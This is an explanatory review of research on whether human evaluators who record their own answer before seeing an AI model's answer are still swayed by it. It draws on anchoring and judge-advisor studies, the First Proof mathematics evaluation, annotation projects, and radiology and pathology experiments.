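# Does seeing a model's answer contaminate evaluators who have already committed to their own?

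## What the protocol is and what contamination would mean

A computer can mark an AI system's answers to a multiple-choice test, but a proof or a label for an ambiguous sentence usually needs an evaluator, the person or model that decides how good the output is. Some projects use a commit-then-compare protocol, in which the evaluator does the task and records an initial answer before seeing the model's answer and judging it. This is meant to stop the model's answer from shaping the evaluator's own view.

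*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how a group of eleven mathematicians worked roughly this way in early 2026. They chose ten questions from their own research that they had solved but never posted online, published the questions, and put encrypted copies of their solutions on a website. They also ran the questions through two leading models and commented on the best results. Tamara Kolda had contributed a question about solving a very large system of equations efficiently. Kolda judged the best model solution correct, and better than the one in the encrypted file because it needed less computation. It used an idea that Kolda had not seen before but called obvious in hindsight. A search then found the idea in an existing paper, and Kolda planned to borrow parts of the model's solution.

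In this example, the dates don't show that every contributor had finalized their solution before reading a model's attempt. The group encrypted its solutions on February 5, but the tests it reports ran on February 4 and 5, and trials with earlier models had gone on for some weeks. The encryption does show that nobody altered a solution between February 5 and its release on February 13.

### The steps and the four products

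In a strict version of the protocol, the evaluator receives the task with no answer attached, works out an initial answer and stores it where nobody can change it. The next step is exposure, when the evaluator sees the model's answer (or, in other settings, another rater's score or an answer key). The evaluator then rates the model's answer and may also give a revised answer of their own. Finally, somebody settles on a reference answer, which the project will treat as correct when it scores other systems. Exposure can affect the revised answer, the rating and the reference answer, but not the initial answer.

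| Product | In Kolda's case | Can exposure change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answer | The encrypted solution | No, provided the lock came first |
| Revised answer | The improved solution Kolda planned to write | Yes |
| Rating of the model's answer | Correct, and better than Kolda's own | Yes |
| Reference answer | Whichever solution later serves as the yardstick | Yes, if anyone edits or chooses it after exposure |

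Evaluators have to read a solution to rate it, so the rating always comes after exposure, whatever they locked beforehand. The lock helps indirectly, by giving them a fixed record to compare against and the experience of having done the problem. That experience was useful on Mohammed Abouzaid's geometry question, where the two best model solutions built a surface by gluing local pieces together. Abouzaid could tell that the argument must contain a gap, because the solutions never checked that the choices made for neighbouring pieces were compatible, and careful reading then revealed the error.

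An evaluator's own solution can also affect how they judge the model's answer. Joe Kileel found one model answer essentially correct and noted that it used the same algebraic relations as his own, but he described part of its argument as somewhat fidgety. That criticism may be fair, but a reader who had not already found a more direct route might have minded less.

Errors in a reference answer have the widest effect because a project reuses the answer many times. If an evaluator rewrites the answer key after reading one model's output, every later system that reasons like that model may benefit. Two-step checks of answer keys, where a reviewer answers a question and then sees the official answer, carry a similar risk.

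### Anchoring, hindsight bias, automation bias and blinding

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to shift towards a value the judge has just considered, even an uninformative one. In the classic demonstration, which Tversky and Kahneman reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

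An anchor can also come from a person's own work. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from one to eight. The median estimate was 512 in the group that saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 in the group that saw them in descending order, apparently because each group extrapolated from the first few multiplications. The correct answer is 40,320. An evaluator's committed answer may similarly anchor their later judgment, protecting it from the model's influence but also making them less likely to change their mind when the model is right.

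Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an answer, that it was more foreseeable or closer to one's own earlier answer than it was. An evaluator with this bias might mark down a good idea as routine, or wrongly remember having nearly found it. Kolda's comment avoids this by saying plainly that the idea was new to its reader. A written record made in advance also helps, because it makes it harder to claim later that the problem was always easy. For a second set of ten problems, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, asked contributors to register a statement on the novelty and difficulty of their problem in advance. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang estimated a 60–70% chance that a sufficiently advanced AI system would find the right answer and construct the required map, and a 40–50% chance of a clear and correct verification.

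Automation bias means accepting a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows a machine's wrong directive. An evaluator makes an omission error by missing a gap in a proof because the model's text skips over it, and a commission error by replacing a correct label with the model's incorrect one.

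Blinding means withholding information that could sway a judgment. A source-blind evaluator does not know whether an answer came from a model or a person, or from which model, while an answer-blind evaluator has not seen the model's answer. The second First Proof round made its referees source-blind by giving each system's solutions an animal name such as Ocelot or Badger. It also brought in about thirty expert referees, so the people grading a problem were mostly not the people who had solved it. This separation was imperfect, since one referee objected that a solution failed to cite the referee's own paper, and that paper was by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem.

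### Telling learning from contamination

An evaluator who reads a valid proof of a claim they had denied should change their mind. Kolda's revised view of the best method is an improvement, and a good protocol would allow it. Contamination is a change in judgment that is caused by seeing the model's answer but not justified by the evidence in it, so a changed judgment alone doesn't show contamination.

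Research on how people use AI advice draws the same distinction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how such studies measure reliance, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes. When the person starts out right and the advice is wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. When the person starts out wrong and the advice is right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping the answer is a missed chance to learn. If the initial answer and the advice agree, we can't infer anything about reliance, because the final answer would look the same either way.

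When sorted this way, much of the movement can turn out to be harmless. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, wrong advice misled people in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped. The first figure rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer. These people were trying to answer questions correctly rather than grade the AI, so the rates may not apply to evaluators.

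When researchers control what the evaluator sees, they can run a sharper test by checking whether the judgment moves as far towards an answer they know is worthless or wrong. The wheel of fortune is the purest version, because a random number carries no information about the United Nations, so any movement towards it is contamination. In evaluation work, researchers usually plant an error instead. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

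Those pairs of numbers overstate the harm somewhat, because correct suggestions presumably raised the higher figure. A comparison with people who saw no suggestion is cleaner, and *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, had such a control group. On the questions the AI got wrong, participants who saw its suggestions made significantly more errors than those who saw none.

Suppose 10% of evaluators reach a particular wrong answer unaided, and 30% give it after a model proposes it, a gain of 20 percentage points. If a correct answer from the same model also gains 20 points, the evaluators are following the model without telling good answers from bad. If the correct answer gains 60 points, they are mostly learning, though learning would not explain the 20-point gain for the wrong answer. Where answers are numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how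 far a person moves from their initial answer towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists it among the standard measures.

Planted errors are hard to interpret because a wrong answer from a source that is usually right is still some evidence, and a sensible person may give it weight. Dratsch's radiologists had just watched the supposed AI get ten cases out of ten, so some of their movement was a reasonable inference from a misleading record, and the experiment cannot show how much. The test works best when the evaluator could find the error by checking, as with a false step in a proof within their own field. Checking is the evaluator's job, so the source's good track record does not excuse a failure to check.

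### The protocol in annotation work

Commit-then-compare is already used to build datasets. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the language-learning company Duolingo that labels short texts in eleven languages by what they imply about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is an adult, a parent or a vegetarian. The project showed annotators model outputs only after they had made their own judgments, expressly to avoid anchoring. The paper cites, among other work on that risk, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which observed anchoring when crowdworkers labelled deliberately ambiguous material with suggestions from a language model.

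The annotator's initial label in WhoSaidIt was thus answer-blind. The final label, which became the reference answer for scoring models, had less protection:

- GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had helped to shape the guidelines the annotators followed. It summarised patterns in sample texts, and language experts reviewed and consolidated the results.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, influenced which texts people relabelled. The project drew about two texts on which Claude disagreed with the old labels for every one on which it agreed.
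- After the annotators had finished, a senior expert reviewed selected disagreements between annotator and model and made the final decision.

As a precaution, Gao and colleagues had the expert keep the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. They also warn that Claude's scores on the dataset need to be read with the sampling in mind. But they don't report how many labels the expert changed. They do compare the final labels with the old ones using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when two sets of labels match completely. Kappa was 0.80 for "elderly" and only 0.12 for "child". New guidelines, fresh annotators and the expert's review could all have contributed to the disagreement, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of seeing a model's output.

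*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) let annotators revise their own answers after seeing an AI-written comparison. Each annotator first read two messages drafted by AI assistants, marked whether either leaked private information or left out something relevant, chose the better message and explained why. The comparison then appeared, and the annotator could edit everything before saving. It listed what each message contained but gave no verdict on privacy, so it was a milder exposure than a proposed label, although a list can still direct attention to one detail over another. Tamber and colleagues say that this order keeps the comparison from anchoring the initial call. They are right, but their claim does not cover the saved label, which annotators could change after reading the comparison.

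Answering before seeing the model's answer takes extra time, and not every project does it. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators began by correcting a model's labels for sentiment and emotion on 40 text fragments. When the researchers hid the labels, agreement fell slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so they went back to showing the labels for the next 160 fragments. Anchoring would also produce slightly higher agreement when labels are shown, and the trial was too small to determine whether it did.

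### Rating beside a reference answer

In a common alternative design, evaluators don't give an initial answer. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), 47 people rated the responses of ten models to 62 open-ended questions. Each rater saw a response, with the model's name hidden, next to a reference answer that experts had written and checked. They scored the response from 1 (completely unfaithful to the reference) to 5 (completely faithful). The study converts a rating R into a deviation, (5 − R)/4, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the greatest possible distance.

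The study calls this procedure blinded, and it was meant to hide which model wrote each response. But the raters had collected the responses themselves, typing every question into each model's website before the rating phase, so they could have remembered an answer or recognised a model's style. They also had to see the reference answer, because they were scoring how close each response came to it, and they had no independent answer to compare with it.

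Eight of the ten models scored between 78% and 81% deviation, equivalent to an average rating just under 2. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that an open question can have several valid answers and that a correct response structured differently from the reference may score badly. The raters agreed well with one another (intraclass correlation 0.84, where 1 is perfect consistency). But they had all trained on the same pre-scored examples and could all see the same reference, so one would expect high agreement whether or not the reference led them to undervalue good answers.

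## How far a committed judgment moves when another answer is shown

Psychologists have a standard experiment for studying how people respond to another answer after giving their own. A participant, called the judge, estimates a quantity such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final one, which may repeat the first. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, traces this judge-advisor experiment to Sniezek and Buckley, who introduced it in 1995 to separate the effect of advice from the effect of social interaction in group decisions.

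In many of these studies, the judge sees numbers from a computer or from participants in an earlier experiment rather than from a live adviser, much as an evaluator sees a model's output. The judge's two estimates also correspond to the initial and revised answers in the commit-then-compare protocol. But an evaluator has to decide how good the advice was, while a judge only has to end up with a good estimate.

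### Weight of advice

Written as a formula, the weight of advice is:

weight of advice = (revised answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose an evaluator estimates that 40% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, and a model's answer is 60%. If the evaluator revises the estimate to 46%, they have moved 6 of the 20 percentage points towards the model's answer, so the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means the evaluator kept the initial answer, and a weight of 1 means they adopted the model's.

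The formula is undefined when the model also answers 40%, because it divides by zero, and it is unstable when the two answers are close. If the model answers 42% and the evaluator moves to 46% after reconsidering, the weight is 3. An evaluator who reacts against an answer of 60% by dropping to 35% gets a weight of −0.25. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), a study of a game show, cites an estimate that perhaps less than 5% of weights fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

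Researchers often clip these weights, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. This can make a group appear to move towards the model's answer when its average judgment has not changed. If three evaluators start at 40%, see an answer of 60% and finish at 30%, 40% and 50%, their weights are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, which average zero. Clipping changes the −0.5 to 0 and raises the average to 0.17.

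The measure also needs a reasonably fine scale. An evaluator who gives an essay 3 out of 5 and then sees a model's score of 4 can't move partway toward it unless half marks are allowed. When evaluators choose between options, researchers usually count how often the final decision matches the advice, which is an even cruder measure.

### Typical weights and the case for 0.5

An early review of this research put the typical weight at 0.2 to 0.3. A later meta-analysis, which *Advice taking when the stakes are high* also cites, found 0.39. Its average was 0.48 for advice that researchers had presented as high in quality and 0.32 for advice presented as low in quality. People therefore discount advice presented as poor, but they still move about a third of the way towards it.

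These averages can conceal very different behaviour. A mean of 0.39 could come from everybody moving 39% of the way towards the advice, or from 39% of people adopting it outright and the rest ignoring it. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues have begun a meta-analysis of the separate strategies behind the average, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*. The difference matters for an evaluation project because a few evaluators copying the model would need a different remedy from everyone drifting slightly towards it.

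Researchers often treat 0.5 as the rational weight, and so describe the usual figures as a bias towards one's own answer. The benchmark follows from a short calculation. Assume that the judge and the adviser are equally good, and that their errors are independent, average zero and have the same variance, σ². If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the variance of the error in the final estimate is

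(1 − w)²σ² + w²σ²

The error variance is smallest when the judge splits the difference (w = 0.5), which halves it to σ²/2. A judge who moves only 30% of the way still gets most of that reduction, with a variance of 0.58σ².

When one party is better, the best weight on the model's answer becomes the evaluator's error variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the model's typical error is half the size of the evaluator's, the best weight is 0.8, and if it is twice the size, 0.2. Evaluators rarely know these variances, so they have to guess. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, by Bednarik and Schultze, compares a weighted average of this kind with a plain average and with picking whichever estimate seems better. Earlier work had compared only the plain average and picking, and had found that averaging was usually more accurate.

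All of this concerns the accuracy of the final estimate, but a more accurate estimate can be a worse standard for judging the model. If an evaluator starts at 40, sees the model's answer of 60 and settles on 50, the model's apparent error falls from 20 to 10, whatever the true value is. Averaging the two answers, as textbooks advise, therefore makes the model look more accurate than it did against the evaluator's first estimate.

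### Advice that people know to be useless

A weight of 0.3 may be sensible if the advice is any good, but useless advice should get a weight of zero. *On the inability to ignore useless advice* (Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2017) reports four judge-advisor experiments in which people made numerical estimates, received advice that the researchers had introduced as useless, and then gave their final estimates. The final estimates still moved systematically towards the advice.

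Some judges may have doubted the description and decided to give the advice a little credit. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt therefore controlled for deliberate use of the advice, and judgments still moved toward it. They attribute this remaining movement to anchoring, and found that the anchoring effect did not depend on the quality of the advice. If the same holds for AI output, evaluators would deliberately rely more on a better model's answer, but even a worthless answer would shift their judgments through anchoring.

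Schultze's earlier dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (2010), reports experiments with advice that was even more clearly useless. Some judges saw what they believed were random numbers from a computer, and they still did not discount them completely. The dissertation offers two explanations. People may see some validity in the numbers where there is none. They may also ask themselves whether the number could be right, which brings to mind facts that fit it, and those facts then influence the new estimate.

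The random numbers also help to rule out politeness as the reason judges move. Treffenstädt recounts a suggestion that judges move slightly toward advice so that advisers won't feel ignored and stop helping. That reason doesn't apply to a random number generator, although a participant might still try to please the experimenter.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that committing to an answer does not stop contamination. The judges had already given their own answers, yet they shifted them towards advice that gave them no reason to do so. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune study, by contrast, people saw the number before they had an answer of their own.

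The result carries over best to evaluation tasks that resemble the original ones, such as scoring an essay out of 100 or estimating a probability. In these tasks, an evaluator often has only a rough feeling that, say, 60 is about right, and seeing another number can shift it. A useless number would presumably do little to change the judgment of a mathematician who has proved that a statement is false, because the proof supports that judgment.

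### The distance between the two answers

An evaluator's response to a model's answer depends on how far that answer is from their own. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015) tested this effect of distance in six experiments, reported in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*. In the first, 27 students each estimated 60 distances between capital cities in the European Union. They were then shown advice that they believed came from someone who had ranked seventh out of 100 on the same task, but a computer had produced it by raising or lowering the student's own estimate by between 5% and 75%.

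When the advice was closest, students kept their initial estimate about 80% of the time. The weight of advice rose steeply as the advice moved further from their estimate, then declined slowly. The absolute size of the shift kept growing with distance, up to 75%. A second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the calories in different foods, produced the same pattern.

An evaluator can give a more distant answer less weight and still move further toward it. A weight of 0.4 on an answer 10 points from their own moves their judgment 4 points, while a weight of 0.3 on an answer 50 points away moves it 15. A badly wrong model answer could therefore do more damage than a slightly wrong one, even though the evaluator gives it less weight.

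Students who saw an estimate close to their own rarely changed their answer, but they became more confident in it, which the weight of advice doesn't measure. In the first experiment, this gain disappeared once the advice was about 35% to 40% away from the student's estimate. The extra confidence was unfounded because the computer had derived the advice from the student's own estimate. The students couldn't know that, and agreement from a skilled, independent adviser would have been a good reason to feel more confident.

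If a model makes the same mistake as an evaluator, seeing its answer may make the evaluator less inclined to check their work again. Comparing the evaluator's initial and revised answers would not reveal this, because the two are identical. A project could detect it by recording the evaluator's confidence before and after they see the model's answer.

### Pathologists and a fallible AI

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested specialists judging material in their own field rather than students guessing distances. The 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again, this time with an AI model's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

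The researchers used a working model's real output, mistakes included. The model identified cells accurately in about half the images and made substantial errors in the others. Even so, its help reduced the experts' mean error, from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

To avoid weights outside the range from 0 to 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a normalised version of the measure:

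|revised − initial| / (|revised − AI| + |revised − initial|)

The average weight given to the AI's advice was 0.51, well above the usual weight for human advice. It was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, so the experts relied on the AI more when they had less time. Those with more experience relied on it less. In a statistical model predicting the expert's second estimate, the expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate had similar influence, with coefficients of 0.55 and 0.44.

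The figure of 0.51 probably overstates the AI's influence, because the normalised measure ignores direction and so counts moves away from the AI's estimate as influence. If an expert first says 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and then says 30%, the ordinary weight is −0.5 but the normalised one is 0.25. People who judge a difficult image twice, two weeks apart, often give different answers even without help. Some of the 0.51 is probably this ordinary inconsistency, but the experiment had no group that repeated the task unaided, so its share is unknown.

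The coefficient of 0.44 reflects direction but has a related weakness. The AI's estimate and the expert's second estimate both depend on what is in the image, so the first would help to predict the second even if the expert never saw the AI's answer. Rosbach and colleagues did find that the pull persisted, though more weakly, when the AI's advice was poor. That makes a real effect likely, but its size remains uncertain.

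They also counted harmful changes of mind. A sample needs at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, so they treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 AI-assisted judgments, or about 7%, an expert who had been right at first switched to the wrong side after seeing an AI estimate that was also wrong. This could not have happened in many of the 560 judgments, because the AI was right or the expert had started out wrong, so the rate among the remaining cases must be higher than 7%.

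In another 29 judgments, an expert who had been wrong switched to the correct side, following the AI. On this yes-or-no question, the changes that followed the AI did slightly more harm than good, even though the AI made the percentage estimates more accurate overall. Estimates can therefore improve on average while more of them fall on the wrong side of the threshold that a decision depends on.

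Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, with 19 in each condition, but it seemed to make them worse. The mean error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, though with so few cases this difference is only suggestive.

### Collins's objection

In the blog post *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) argues that researchers are too quick to call it bias when people follow an AI they believe to be accurate. His main example is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which online workers used background data to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI was 85% accurate and chose training examples that matched that figure. In one experiment, the AI was only about 60% accurate on the main task.

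Workers who saw the AI's predictions did worse than unaided workers on the cases the AI got wrong and much better on the cases it got right. Rastogi and colleagues took the worse results as evidence of harm from anchoring. Collins replies that workers could have avoided them only by ignoring the AI altogether, which would have been unreasonable given what they had been told.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a worker is right 60% of the time unaided, believes the AI is right 85% of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. When the two disagree on a pass-or-fail question, exactly one is right. The probability that the AI is right and the worker wrong is 0.85 × 0.40 = 0.34, and the probability of the reverse is 0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09. The worker should expect the AI to be right in 79% of disagreements. If the AI's true accuracy is 60%, it is right in only half of them,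 and following it makes no difference on average. Collins likewise observes that performance in the results was similar whether or not people relied on the AI.

He also points out that a pass-or-fail answer shows only whether the worker agreed with the AI. It doesn't distinguish anchoring, where workers start from the AI's prediction and adjust too little, from a decision to defer to the AI unless they see a clear reason not to.

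This is a good objection to much of the research on AI advice, including part of the pathology study. It is sensible for an expert to give substantial weight to a tool that improves their accuracy, and an average weight near 0.5 is what two equally good judges should give each other under the benchmark. The objection doesn't apply to the useless-advice experiments, because that advice had no accuracy to justify relying on it. Collins himself makes a similar point about the wheel of fortune.

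Collins is also writing about people who want the right answer, whereas evaluators need to measure how often the model is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 15 wrong. An evaluator can check 60 of the answers properly and finds the 9 errors among them. The other 40 are too hard to check, so the evaluator accepts them because the model is usually right. The evaluator then reports an accuracy of 91%, when the true figure is 85%. Each decision to trust the model was reasonable, since 34 of those 40 answers were correct. But the evaluator used the model's reputation as evidence of its performance, so the score partly repeats what people already believed about the model.

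### Carry-over from one item to the next

If evaluators lock in an initial answer before seeing the model's, the model's answer to that question can't affect it. But evaluators usually work through a long list of questions, and seeing the model's answer to one can affect their initial answer to the next.

*Learning Processes in the Judge–Advisor System* (Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt, 2025) measured this directly. In one of its three experiments, 132 students estimated the weights of objects such as a hammer and an umbrella. After each initial estimate, most of them saw an estimate from the best, middle or worst performer in an earlier group of 61 people, and they knew how that adviser had ranked. The rest were a control group and received no advice. The table gives the average error of the students' initial estimates from the second object onwards, as a percentage of the true weight.

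| Adviser | Adviser's own average error | Average error of the students' initial estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 61 | 33% | 84% |
| Middle of 61 | 150% | 120% |
| Worst of 61 | 523% | 235% |
| None | – | 199% |

The students had not seen any advice about the object in front of them when they made these estimates. Good or middling advice about earlier objects had still made them much more accurate. Students with the worst adviser did somewhat worse than the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

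In another experiment, 189 students estimated distances between European capitals. Those who received advice gave final estimates 28 percentage points more accurate than those of students who received none. Only about 5 of those points came from moving towards the advice after seeing it. The rest were already present in the initial estimates, and the weight of advice misses them because it measures only movement from the initial estimate to the final one.

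Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt think that judges learn how high or low their adviser's estimates tend to be and adjust their own to match. This helps if the adviser is accurate. In an evaluation, it could make the evaluator's initial answers resemble the model's for reasons unrelated to the item being judged. If a model marks essays half a grade too generously, an evaluator who sees its mark after every essay may become more generous too. Their later initial marks would then agree better with the model's and seem to confirm them, even though the evaluator locked each mark before seeing the model's.

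The experiments found no significant harm from poor advisers. This is only partly reassuring, because the poor advisers' estimates were off by an average of 146% in one experiment and 523% in another, and people can often recognise numbers like that as implausible. A small, consistent error in a model's answers is much harder to notice.

Earlier items can affect a judgment even when nobody gives advice. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, examined scores that online workers gave to machine translations in batches of 100. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher when they followed a highly scored one than when they followed a poorly scored one. Among the good workers, the effect was strongest in the first third of a batch and much smaller in the last third, perhaps because they were still working out how to use the scale at the start.

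In two tasks with binary answers, the effect was reversed. Workers were less likely to repeat the answer they had just given, possibly because they expected the answers to alternate more than they really did.

In the translation data, averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order and so shared the same bias. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a different random order, which turns the shared bias into noise that averages out. They don't expect the effect to change the ranking of translation systems much, since the order of the systems was already random. But the scores of individual translations remain biased, which matters for a project that uses each score as a reference answer.

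Collecting all the initial answers before showing any of the model's would keep evaluators from learning the model's habits before they commit. Random ordering would not, because every order contains the same model. In the pathology study, the experts finished all 20 images unaided before they saw the AI's answers. The PrivacyAlign annotators saw an AI-written comparison right after their initial judgment of each pair of messages, so from the second pair onwards, even their initial judgments could reflect what earlier comparisons had taught them to look for.

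## Committing first compared with seeing the model's answer first

Judge-advisor experiments show that people still revise their committed answers after seeing advice. Because every participant commits first, these experiments can't show whether committing first reduces the advice's influence. Testing that requires comparing a commit-first procedure, in which people record an answer before seeing the model's, with an AI-first procedure, in which they can see the model's answer from the start.

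Most of these comparisons come from medicine. They are still relevant to evaluation because, on a yes-or-no question, a doctor whose final answer matches the AI's has in effect marked the AI's answer correct.

### Veterinary radiologists with an AI tool

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) is an early detailed test. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, read 40 X-rays of dogs and recorded whether each of 33 findings was present. An AI tool estimated the likelihood of every finding and flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw this output alongside the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional reading before they saw the output, and could then revise it. The researchers balanced the two groups for experience, with a median of nine years in each.

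| Result for final diagnoses | AI-first | Commit-first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, all findings | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding the AI had flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Reported a finding the AI had not flagged | 7% | 8% |
| Jump in reported findings at the 60% threshold | 24 points | 11 points |

Overall agreement is high in both groups mainly because most findings were absent and the AI flagged only 11% of them. On the flagged findings, which are more informative, the AI-first group agreed with the AI six percentage points more often. If the order made no difference, a gap at least that large in the expected direction would still occur about 7% of the time.

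A radiologist and an AI may agree simply because they see the same thing, so Fogliato and colleagues also looked at findings just above and just below the AI's threshold for flagging. A finding the AI scores at 61% is hardly more likely to be real than one it scores at 59%, but only the first gets a flag. If the flags had no influence, radiologists should report the two about equally often.

In the AI-first group, radiologists reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold (55% to 59%) and 48% of those just above it (60% to 65%). The commit-first group reported 25% and 40%. The jumps in the table come from a statistical model that also allows for the gradual rise in reported findings as the AI's estimate increases. The difference between the two groups' jumps was statistically significant (p < 0.01).

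### What the remaining jump can mean

After seeing the AI output, the radiologists in the commit-first group revised only 70 of 10,560 findings, or 5% of the findings where they had initially disagreed with the AI. So few revisions make it less likely that the group's 11-point jump was contamination that got through despite the provisional reading.

In 47 of the 70 revisions, the radiologist added a finding that the AI had flagged. The AI flagged roughly 1,160 of the 10,560, so these additions affected about 4% of flagged findings. Unless the additions were concentrated just above the threshold, most of the jump must already have been present in the provisional readings, which the radiologists made before seeing any flags for the image.

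The jump could have several causes. With only 40 images, the findings just above the threshold may by chance have been easier to see than those just below it. The statistical model may also have fitted the gradual rise poorly. And because the radiologists saw the AI output after every image, they may have learned its patterns, as judges did in the experiments by Schultze, Stern and Schulz-Hardt. Running the same analysis on the provisional readings alone would show how much of the jump came before exposure.

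Both groups read the same images, so any peculiarity of the images should affect both. The 13-point difference between the jumps is therefore a better estimate of the effect of order than either jump alone. In the raw percentages, the AI-first group's rate rose by 28 points and the commit-first group's by 15, which gives the same difference.

The groups had only eight and eleven people, though, so a few unusually trusting or sceptical radiologists could account for part of the difference. The researchers had calculated beforehand that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting the effect they expected.

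The order seemed to matter most for less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that wouldn't need immediate care, the AI-first group reported it 76% of the time and the commit-first group 65%. For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%. The gap was also larger for findings on which radiologists often disagree (73% against 64%) and close to zero for the rest. Fogliato and colleagues made these comparisons after seeing the main results, so they need to be tested again. If the results are similar, committing first would help evaluators most on ambiguous items that they don't consider especially important.

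### When the AI was right and when it was wrong

The study also compared accuracy, using the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the reference answer. For the findings where this reference was most reliable, the AI-first group was right 96% of the time when the AI was right, and the commit-first group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the AI-first group was right 62% of the time and the commit-first group 66%. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures, but their direction is what one would expect if the AI-first group was following the AI without telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

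A clinic might reasonably prefer the AI-first procedure, because the AI was right on 94% of all findings and a small gain on those could outweigh a larger loss on the other 6%. An evaluator cares more about the 6%, because those are the errors the evaluation is supposed to find. On the most reliable findings, the AI-first radiologists agreed with 38% of the AI's errors and the commit-first radiologists with 34%. Much of that 34% is probably not contamination, since people and AI tools can make the same mistake independently.

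If Mars had scored its tool by how often it agreed with a radiologist's final diagnosis, the tool would have scored 91% with the AI-first procedure and 89% with the commit-first one, compared with 94% against the majority view. Individual radiologists depart from the majority view, which lowers the tool's score in both procedures. Seeing the tool's answer offsets some of that loss, so the AI-first score is closer to 94%. That doesn't make it a better measurement, because seeing the answer would probably raise a worse tool's score too.

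### Comparisons with less specialised tasks

Studies of online workers have had mixed results. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) studied people who made predictions with the help of an algorithmic risk assessment. According to Fogliato and colleagues, requiring people to make their own prediction first improved overall performance only marginally. They also cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in which people who decided first relied less on wrong AI advice. Another 2021 study, led by Fogliato, found no anchoring and no difference in performance between people who answered first and people who saw the model's answer first.

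Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they can accept its answer. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) lists several versions, in which people have to decide before seeing the recommendation, wait 30 seconds for it, or ask for it. Earlier studies found that these designs can take more time and make people trust the AI less.

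A commit-first procedure combines recording an answer with having evidence of one's own, and a shopping experiment helps to separate the two. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to rate four products, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants first rated each product from its description. Half then saw an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. Everyone rated the product again after each step. The researchers varied whether the summary and the reviews were positive or negative, so the two sometimes conflicted.

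The AI summary had more influence when it came before the reviews. The study's statistical model implies that a summary moved attitudes to the product towards its own verdict by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came first and 0.4 points when it came second. The reviews had about the same influence in either position.

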